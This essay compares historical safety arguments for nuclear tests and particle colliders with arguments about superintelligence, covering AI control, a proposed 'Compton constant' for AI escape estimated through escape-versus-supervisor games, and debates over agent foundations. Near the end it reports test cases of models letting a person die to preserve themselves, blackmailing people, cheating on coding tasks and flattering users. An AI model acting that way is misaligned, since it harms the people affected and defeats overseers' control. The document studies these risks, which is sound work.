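Physicists in the 1940s had to decide whether a new bomb might set fire to the atmosphere before anyone had measured how easily the nuclei in air react. Particle physicists later had to decide whether a new machine might destroy the Earth. In both cases, a bad enough result would have left nobody to repeat the experiment. These experiments might have broken one of the conditions for safe waiting, that the test itself be harmless. Hazardous tests like these are a better comparison for superintelligence than the harmless ones in physics.

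### The fear that a bomb would burn the air

In 1942, about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, were working on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what would happen to the air if such a bomb exploded in it. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, told the story.

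Air is mostly nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse to form other nuclei and release energy. At ordinary temperatures this hardly ever happens, because both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. But an atomic bomb would be enormously hot. If fusion near the bomb released enough heat to make the next layer of air fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet.

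Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss the danger that an atomic bomb could set the air on fire with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, as Bethe remembered it, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) gives July 1943. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not burn. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem on paper and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". When the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, physicists still had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

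The best-known calculation is a secret Los Alamos report called LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, the year after the test. Bethe said that the physicists had settled the question before Trinity and that Konopinski had worked on it at Los Alamos, so LA-602 probably sets out earlier reasoning. But the surviving document does not show how complete that reasoning was in July 1945.

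LA-602 compares two rates in a region of air that a bomb has heated.

1. Nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. The authors assumed 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction, the amount released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus.
2. The new nuclei collide with others and share this energy, which helps to keep the region hot.
3. The nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which emit X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so their energy escapes.
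4. If the region radiates energy faster than fusion produces it, the air cools and the burning dies out.

The authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss by radiation}}{\text{rate of energy production by fusion}}.$$

The reaction cannot sustain itself if $S$ is greater than 1 at every temperature. Since nobody had measured the fusion rate, the authors first assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, however slowly they are moving. They then repeated the calculation with a lower rate for slow nuclei, which rarely overcome their mutual repulsion. Wherever they were uncertain, they chose to overestimate the danger.

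Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The abstract, which appears in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this disquieting and puts the safety factor at only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. It adds that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a hot region large enough to matter, escaping X-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons they hit, providing a further margin.

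The true safety margin was far larger than the factor of 1.6 suggests. Wiescher and Langanke write that nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler than the temperature at which the factor fell to 1.6. At a few million degrees, nitrogen nuclei almost never overcome their repulsion.

The authors concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

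Physicists made the measurements in the early 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One of them, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were wanted. The physicists found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, without igniting the air or the sea.

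The accelerator experiment was a partial test. It produced far too few reactions to start a fire, but two nitrogen nuclei that meet at a given speed behave the same way in an accelerator as in a fireball, so the result applied almost perfectly to the dangerous case. Physicists got it several years after Trinity, too late to affect the decision to run that first test.

### Where "three in a million" came from

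The figure of three in a million, often quoted as the Manhattan Project scientists' estimate of the chance of destroying the world, was originally a limit on acceptable risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who reported a conversation with Compton. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation showed that it was slightly less.

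In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Buck's interview with Compton in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere because it was "simply impossible", and he believed Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. *Nautilus* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

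The number has changed in later retellings. Horgan gives it as "one in three million", a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones, calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. LA-602 doesn't support any of these versions, because its safety factor is a ratio of energies. Turning that ratio into a probability of disaster would have required an estimate of how likely the report's assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much.

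If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, the rule $1/(1+L)$ from the worked example implies that he considered the harm of ending the world about 330,000 times as large as the benefit of the bomb. A risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt that they had to press ahead while trying to quantify the risk, because Germany might be building a bomb too. Inside Science notes that Germany had mostly given up by 1942. The race was therefore largely over before anyone had finished the safety calculation.

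### A calculation that missed a reaction

Nine years after Trinity, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb seriously underestimated its yield. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and that the bomb released 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had counted on this reaction, but fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which produced far more tritium than they expected.

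Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics but had left an important reaction out of their description of this particular bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, a collection of reactions from 1954, quotes Representative Holifield of the congressional committee on atomic energy as saying "you might say it was out of control".

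Bravo's yield was about two and a half times the middle of the predicted range. An error that large in LA-602 would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. LA-602 was more robust than that comparison suggests, because it exaggerated the danger throughout and because real bombs never brought the air near the temperature where the margin was small. A yield prediction, by contrast, estimates the most likely value, so leaving out a reaction directly affects the result.

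The harm at Bravo came from fallout, not from a burning atmosphere. A sound argument that a test will not destroy the world may not address smaller disasters.

### The cosmic-ray argument for particle colliders

Particle accelerators raised the question of a world-ending experiment again. They drive particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together, which packs a lot of energy into a tiny space. Ord and colleagues describe three disasters that people feared:

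- **Vacuum decay:** empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A collision could then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **Strange matter:** a collision might produce a small clump containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If such clumps were stable and had the right charge, one could convert the Earth's atoms into more of the same material.
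- **Black holes:** a collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet.

Physicists could answer fears about colliders with evidence from nature, which the bomb designers had mostly lacked. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy the Earth or a star, they should have done so long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, against the fear of vacuum decay.

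Cosmic rays are an imperfect guide to collider safety because the two kinds of collision can leave debris moving at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits an atom at rest, the debris flies off at great speed and may pass through its surroundings without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave slow debris, which has more time to do damage. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and a colleague addressed this problem for strange matter by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any dangerous clumps of strange matter from these collisions until forming stars absorbed them. If such clumps destroyed stars, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this the physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York.

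Their argument had around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe that their own planet has survived. If vacuum decay were common, almost every planet would be gone, but anyone still alive would live on one of the exceptions and see billions of years of apparent safety, just as we do. The Earth's survival is therefore not enough to show that such disasters are rare.

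Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument by using the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, observers should usually find themselves on planets that formed early, before most places had been destroyed. Suppose, for illustration, that a bubble reached any given place after a billion years on average, and that intelligent life took equally long to develop everywhere. A planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would then be

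$$e^{4} \approx 55$$

times as likely to survive until its observers appeared. Almost all observers would live on early planets, and it would be a strange coincidence that we live on one that formed as late as the Earth. Using estimates of when planets formed, together with earlier work on accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

RHIC had been running for five years when a flaw was found in the argument that it was safe. Correcting the flaw strengthened the argument, but the correction relies on a model of planet formation and on reasoning about observers that philosophers still dispute. If that reasoning is right, it also weakens the evidence of safety from surviving an AI release. The earlier calculations counted each survival as some evidence of safety, but if a disaster would have killed everyone, survival is the only outcome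 anyone could have observed.

### The layered argument about black holes

Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the argument that colliders would not make dangerous black holes changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, might produce them under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black holes would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on the theory.

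Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. Their argument has three layers, and each applies if the one before it fails.

1. **The black holes would evaporate.** Several different physical theories predict this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single one.
2. **If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge.** Matter slows a charged black hole easily, so the Earth would have trapped those made by cosmic rays. The planet's survival suggests that these are harmless. To pose a new danger, black holes from a collider would have to lose their charge quickly without evaporating, a combination that current physics makes unlikely.
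3. **If they were stable and neutral, observations would still rule out a rapid disaster.** In some scenarios, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would quickly destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers see such stars that are far too old for this to be happening.

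As with the AI monitors, the layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers had an independent 1 in 100 chance of error, all three would be wrong only once in a million times. But the layers come from the same two authors and rely on some of the same physics, so they could share a mistake. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake would be 100 times larger than the chance of three independent errors.

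Johnson, a legal scholar, suggests that the changing arguments could be evidence that the researchers started from the answer they wanted. In 2010 the CERN theorist John Ellis called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", because the answer always came back to cosmic rays. I don't think the changes count strongly against the conclusion that the experiments were safe, since people should replace an argument when they find a flaw in it. But the changes do show that confident experts several times relied on something that later turned out to be wrong or uncertain.

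Independent reviewers were also scarce. CERN has said that half of the world's particle physicists do their research there, and all five members of its safety group came from its own theory division. A safety assessment may also need knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide. For example, nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and the LHC might have been the first machine to confirm it.

CERN's engineers also had some embarrassing failures. In 2007 a design defect made one of the LHC's magnet units explode during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, said that its engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", even though the design had been through four engineering reviews. The following year, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Neither failure made a black hole more likely, and Johnson does not conclude that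 the LHC was dangerous, but the 2007 failure shows that skilled people can miss a simple error even after repeated checks.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues expressed the general problem in a formula. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

A safety report gives only $P(X\mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is unsound.

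In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so readers give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also think that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times 10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A more precise version of the original calculation would hardly help. Instead, someone would have to check the argument or find an independent one that leads to the same conclusion.

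A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though many were rounding or copying mistakes. These figures are at best a rough guide to how often safety arguments in physics are flawed, since many experts may have examined those arguments.

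Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to make the flaw rate easier to estimate. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Castle Bravo's designers used a flawed model. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

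The hardest number to estimate is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC and supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a risk that low without a substantial argument.

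I think the safety report did leave open the risk of disaster if its argument was flawed, but a bad argument for safety does not make an experiment dangerous. The 1999 assurance about black holes and the first version of the cosmic-ray argument were both wrong, yet neither mistake hid a real danger. The risk given a flaw depends on why anyone feared a disaster. The fear of black holes rested on a chain of speculative assumptions, so a low number seems defensible there. The formula's answer depends heavily on this judgment, so it need not rule out every experiment.

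The formula also applies to Bethe's claim that ignition was "simply impossible". Ord and colleagues note that an argument can show an event to be impossible only if it is sound. Bethe had very good reason to trust the physics, but the judgment that Trinity was safe still depended on a chain of reasoning that he and a few colleagues had checked in secret.

### What AI has in place of tested theory and cosmic rays

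The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate what would happen in conditions that nobody had created, relying mainly on two well-understood facts: positive charges repel each other, and hot electrons radiate energy. LA-602 used these facts to derive a limit on energy gains at every temperature. AI researchers have no comparable laws connecting a system's training to how it will behave once it could take over. They can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they cannot yet derive a limit on its misbehaviour at every level of capability.

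AI also lacks a natural precedent like cosmic-ray collisions. The cosmic-ray argument works only if similar collisions have happened many times, at energies at least as high, and a disaster would have left traces that astronomers could see. The nearest equivalents for AI are people, companies and governments. Some of them have been very powerful, and humanity has survived them all. But they depended on the cooperation of many other people, and none was far more capable than everyone else at nearly every task. Their record is some evidence about moderately powerful AIs, such as those that Barnett and colleagues compare to Microsoft, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

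Researchers can still copy LA-602's method of assuming the worst wherever they are uncertain. In AI this approach is called control. Developers assume a model may be trying to defeat their safeguards, and aim to show the safeguards would hold anyway. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers have proposed a structure for a safety case of this kind, but nobody has demonstrated one for a powerful AI that might be misaligned.

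Assuming the worst is also harder with AI. LA-602 could exaggerate the fusion rate because physicists knew that two nuclei could hardly react more often than they touched. Nobody knows the corresponding upper limit on what a superintelligence could think of. If developers assume only the attacks they can imagine, they may leave something out, as Bravo's designers did with lithium-7.

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

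In 2025 Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues proposed that AI researchers estimate a number like the one in Buck's story, the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They call it the Compton constant. They point out that safety standards for other dangerous technologies already use numbers. American rules, for example, call for keeping core damage in nuclear reactors below once per 10,000 years of operation.

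Engels and colleagues suggest estimating the constant by having AI systems play against each other. One system tries to escape supervision, another tries to stop it, and researchers measure how the results change as both become more capable. If the contests were realistic enough, the failure rate would estimate the real risk. The contests in the paper were much simpler, and the researchers had to instruct the models to be deceptive. They acknowledge that a model playing an escaping AI is very different from one that actually escapes.

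A single probability also leaves out how often people take the risk. If developers face the same risk $p$ at regular intervals $\tau$, the time until their chance of having kept control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

With one risky release a year, this "control half-life" is about 69 years if each release carries a 1 percent risk and 6.6 years if each carries a 10 percent risk.

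The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) presented the proposal as a call for AI companies to repeat the safety calculations made before Trinity. Tegmark told the newspaper that companies had to calculate the percentage and that it was not enough to "feel good about it". He expected a figure agreed on by several companies to create the political will for international safety rules. His own estimate was 90 percent.

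Other estimates differ widely. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk at about 10 to 20 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. The comparison with Trinity may make such numbers seem more reliable than they are, because Tegmark and LeCun have no equation that both accept. Bethe and Teller disagreed at first, but they could examine the same equation and come to agree about nitrogen.

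Publishing a calculation would still be useful, because outsiders could look for its mistakes. But a low estimate would need the correction that Ord and colleagues describe. Suppose a company announced a Compton constant of one in a million, and outside experts saw a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in the argument and a 5 percent risk of losing control if the argument was flawed. The formula gives a total risk of about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the company's figure. That is below the 1 percent limit in the worked example, but far above the limit for anyone who thinks the loss is a million times the gain.

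## Whether a claim may be accepted on theory alone

The physicists at Los Alamos could not safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they relied on theory. People may be tempted to accept claims about superintelligence on theory too, if nobody can safely run the decisive test.

If the lack of a safe decisive test were a reason to accept a claim, people could accept both "a superintelligence would resist shutdown" and its opposite, "a superintelligence would accept shutdown", since neither has such a test. LA-602 was convincing because it drew on physics that people had already tested in harmless experiments, not because nobody could safely test its conclusion.

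The premise also has a problem, because whether the test is safe depends on which claim is true. If a superintelligence would let people switch it off, running one and pressing the switch would be harmless. Before the test, people can say only that nobody knows it to be safe, because saying it would be fatal assumes an answer to the question being tested.

### Believing, accepting and acting

A person can believe a claim to some degree, for example by giving it a probability of 20 percent. Accepting a claim as established goes further and means relying on it without checking it again, as engineers rely on Newton's mechanics when they design a bridge. A person can also act on the possibility that a claim is true, as homeowners do when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

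The severity of a possible harm affects how developers should act, but it is not evidence that the harm will occur. In the worked example, where releasing a dangerous system loses 100 times what releasing a safe one gains, developers should hold back if they put the risk above about 1 percent. A developer who thinks a warning has only a 5 percent chance of being true should therefore still hold back. If the loss were a million times the gain, the case for holding back would be far stronger, but the probability that the warning is true would still be 5 percent.

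People can confuse whether a claim has been established with whether it deserves attention. Defenders may conclude that a claim is true because ignoring it would be too risky, and critics may conclude that they can ignore it because nobody has established it.

Working on a theory is also a way of acting. Dawid notes that physicists can have good reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with whether it is right. For instance, developing an existing idea before starting a tedious search for others may be more efficient. String theorists were very confident in the 1990s, but according to Dawid in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, they now tend to defend the theory as worth pursuing instead of stressing its chances of being correct. Researchers in agent foundations can defend their work in the same way without anyone having to accept their claims first.

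### How a failed search can support a theory

Dawid thinks that physicists can sometimes raise their belief in an untested theory. He calls this non-empirical confirmation, using "confirmation" as Bayesian philosophers do, for any increase in a theory's probability. The evidence is something the theory does not predict, usually a fact about how research has gone. Dawid asks only whether the theory is viable, which is a weaker standard than truth. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data that people could collect within some range, such as collisions up to a certain energy.

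He relies on three arguments:

- **No alternatives:** scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the problem and have not found one.
- **Unexpected explanation:** the theory turns out to explain things that nobody designed it to explain.
- **Meta-induction:** earlier theories in the same field that had the same kind of support usually passed their tests.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the first of these into mathematical form. Their reasoning runs as follows.

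1. Some unknown number of theories would satisfy the field's constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. These include theories that nobody has thought of, which philosophers call unconceived alternatives.
2. The more such rivals there are, the more likely scientists are to find one.
3. The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that scientists happen to have hit on the right theory, since they have no perfect method for picking it out.
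4. A long search that finds nothing therefore suggests that there are few rivals, and this makes the existing theory more likely to be viable.

Let $T$ mean that the theory is viable, $F$ that the search has failed, and $Y_k$ that there are $k$ rivals. Then

$$P(T\mid F)=\sum_k P(T\mid Y_k)\,P(Y_k\mid F).$$

The failed search changes only the second factor, the probability of each possible number of rivals. Dawid and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, $P(T\mid F)$ is greater than $P(T)$. This holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

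Unconceived alternatives are central here because by definition they fit the existing data as well as the known theory does, so those data cannot rule them out. Only something outside the data, such as the history of the search for alternatives, can indicate how many there are.

The count also depends on what people regard as a different theory. Dawid and colleagues do not count a changed parameter as a new theory, and they point out that scientists often apply the argument to general principles. Before 2012, for example, particle physicists strongly expected to find some version of the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of particles, because they knew of no other principle that fitted the data. They did not particularly trust any one detailed model of it.

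### How much the argument can add

A search may also fail because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a theory has either no rivals or many. It has a 90 percent chance of being viable if it has no rivals and a 10 percent chance if it has many. If many rivals exist, a search misses them all 10 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. The table shows how the theory's probability of being viable changes when a search finds no rivals.

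| Initial chance of no rivals | Initial chance that the problem is hard | Theory before the search | Theory after the failed search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 20% |

In the first row, the probability that the problem is hard also rises from 50 to 63 percent, so the failed search supports both explanations equally. In the last row, the search barely changes the probability that the theory is true.

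Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that Bayesians count any increase in probability as confirmation, however tiny, and that the formal proof cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase. Menon thought the argument becomes significant only if people tune their initial probabilities implausibly. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. This is a reasonable answer for particle physics, but it makes the argument depend on the field's past success, which a new field does not have.

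Philippe van Basshuysen objected to the third step in van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, arguing that an empiricist has no reason to think that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has. Scientists do not pick theories at random, like lottery tickets, so having more rivals need not make a theory less probable. Anyone who already rejects non-empirical evidence can reject this step too, so the proof gives them no reason to accept such evidence.

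Van Basshuysen also offered a counterexample, which is less convincing. Ten hypotheses each start at 10 percent, and five of them imply some background assumption. When one of the five is ruled out, the background assumption becomes less likely, and van Basshuysen calculates that the other four fall slightly below 10 percent even though they have fewer rivals. But the calculation counts the elimination of that hypothesis twice. Ordinary Bayesian updating on it already lowers the background assumption from 50 to 44 percent, and it leaves each of the nine remaining hypotheses at about 11 percent.

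The original proof also assumed that the number of rivals does not depend on how hard the problem is. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proved a more general version without this assumption. The mathematics is therefore fairly robust, and the practical disagreement is mostly about which initial probabilities to use.

Dawid relies on more than a failed search for alternatives. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weakness of the argument from a failed search, and cites his later view that significant support requires at least two of the three arguments together. Past success helps because it makes it less likely that alternatives exist but are too hard for physicists to find. If physicists were missing alternatives for that reason, their earlier theories should have failed more often.

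Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that a field should support work on rival theories if it wants to use a failed search for alternatives as evidence. The failure is informative only if people have really searched. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), which criticizes Dawid's account, also puts great weight on developing many competing theories.

### Theories that people trust with their lives

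The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory called loop quantum gravity, accepts that scientists use non-empirical arguments. Kepler trusted Copernicus's astronomy before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before the 1919 eclipse. But in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), Rovelli calls such trust a "preliminary appraisal" that helps theorists decide what to develop. He argues that only empirical tests can make a theory reliable enough for other people to depend on.

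People routinely trust their lives to Newton's mechanics and electromagnetic theory where those theories are known to work. But Rovelli writes, "No sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory." He thinks that describing both kinds of theory by a degree of belief hides this difference, and that the word "confirmation" hides it further, because most people take it to mean very strong evidence. Some string theorists were therefore pleased to hear that their theory had a lot of confirmation.

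Rovelli also attacks the no-alternatives argument. String theorists call their theory "the only game in town", and supporters of loop quantum gravity say the same about theirs. Both can be right, because the two groups start from different assumptions about what a theory of gravity has to achieve. Almost any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong.

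Rovelli's other evidence is string theory's record. Its supporters expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce particles predicted by supersymmetry, an idea closely linked to string theory, but none appeared. The theory is flexible enough to accommodate this result, but Rovelli argues that by Bayesian standards each disappointment should lower the probability that it is correct. He was astonished that the string theorist Joe Polchinski put that probability at 98.5 percent.

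Repeated and independent tests are a large part of what makes a theory trustworthy, and a single significance figure does not measure them. Rovelli's line between reliable and tentative theories is therefore not quite right. He treats the five-sigma evidence for the Higgs particle as 99.9999 percent confidence, but OPERA had six-sigma evidence that neutrinos travelled faster than light, and that result was wrong.

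Dawid partly agrees. He writes that no field of science has ever had a conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and he doesn't expect physics to produce one. In *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference, he says that empirical confirmation will always be the ultimate judge of a theory.

Dawid insists, however, that there are many degrees of confidence between "established" and "no idea". He also argues that interpreting data requires the kind of reasoning that Rovelli distrusts. In the late 1990s, two groups of astronomers measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and inferred that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The measurements were clear, but it took years to rule out other reasons the stars might look faint. In the end, astronomers had to judge that they had not overlooked a good explanation. Dawid sees no reason to dismiss that kind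 of judgment entirely when there are no data, if it counts when there are.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that untested theories deserve no belief, but Rovelli's distinction still holds for decisions about safety. Launching a superintelligence would entrust everyone's life to a theory of how it will behave, and a theory that has had only a preliminary appraisal is not good enough for that. This applies equally to a theory that predicts the system will be friendly.

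### Agent foundations by Dawid's standards

Dawid's three arguments give agent foundations much less support than they give string theory. A large community of physicists has worked on string theory for decades. Agent foundations has probably never had more than a few dozen full-time researchers, and many of them have been looking for ways to build a safe agent rather than for rival accounts of how a superintelligence would behave. Their failure to find such a rival would be only weak evidence that few exist.

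For decades, most neural networks used a complicated S-shaped function to process signals. Researchers then found that a much simpler function, which returns either its input or zero, whichever is larger, works far better. Yudkowsky uses this example in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, to argue that the first attempt to align a superintelligence will rely on clumsy methods. The same history is also a reason to be less confident in the theory behind the list. If researchers who could run experiments every day took decades to find a better function, a small field without a decisive experiment may have missed a better theory.

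Some claims already have rivals. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which advanced AI consists of many specialized services, with no single agent pursuing goals of its own. Another rival concerns how AI is trained. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced creatures that love ice cream, a result that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and two colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training directly adjusts every parameter of the network. They consider AI training closer to the way a person learns, as when someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest predictably comes to condemn it too.

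This rival account also has difficulties. Medieval merchants grew up with exactly that teaching, and some of them devised contracts to get around it. But it is a serious alternative that predicts something different about superintelligence, so defenders of the evolution argument cannot say that a search for alternatives found none.

Theory alone supports general claims better than specific ones, as it did with the Higgs mechanism. Few people dispute that an agent with a long-range goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but people do dispute whether training will produce such an agent and how strong that reason would be compared with its other motives. The lack of alternatives may therefore support the claim about idealized agents but give little support to a prediction about the systems that companies will build.

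The field's record of success is the weakest part of the case. Dawid and colleagues concluded that their argument could in principle support philosophical theories, but that nobody could use data to measure how strongly, because such theories have no record of empirical testing. Much of agent foundations is in the same position. Writers on superintelligence deserve credit for expecting generally capable AI when many experts thought it far off, but futurists with no particular theory of agents expected it too. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make models with today's abilities behave in a friendly way.

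A track record may also be harder to build for claims about superintelligence than for physics. Dawid regards his method as scientific because people can check whether theories they trusted on non-empirical grounds later pass real tests, and adjust their trust in the method accordingly. If a superintelligence did kill everyone, nobody would be left to record that the claim was right, so people could only ever record that it was wrong. The method therefore needs other claims from the same theory that people could live to see confirmed, such as predictions about weaker systems.

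### The charge that the claims are unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply such predictions. The critics say the theory would most naturally predict that models plot to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and they rarely catch a model doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer is little evidence about what a chatbot wants.

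The critics think this answer would justify any suspicion. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The critics also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring each new observation compatible with the theory only after it has been made, a method they call closer to theology than to science.

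In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite observations. In one test, several AI models chose to let a person die to save themselves. Other models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users excessively and encouraged delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is what one would expect if training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is rare and recognizably human.

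They have a point about the word "alien". But humans have done nearly every bad thing imaginable, so a theory of "human drives" can also accommodate almost any misconduct. Nor would an AI with human drives and superhuman abilities be especially reassuring, unless its drives were those of an unusually decent person.

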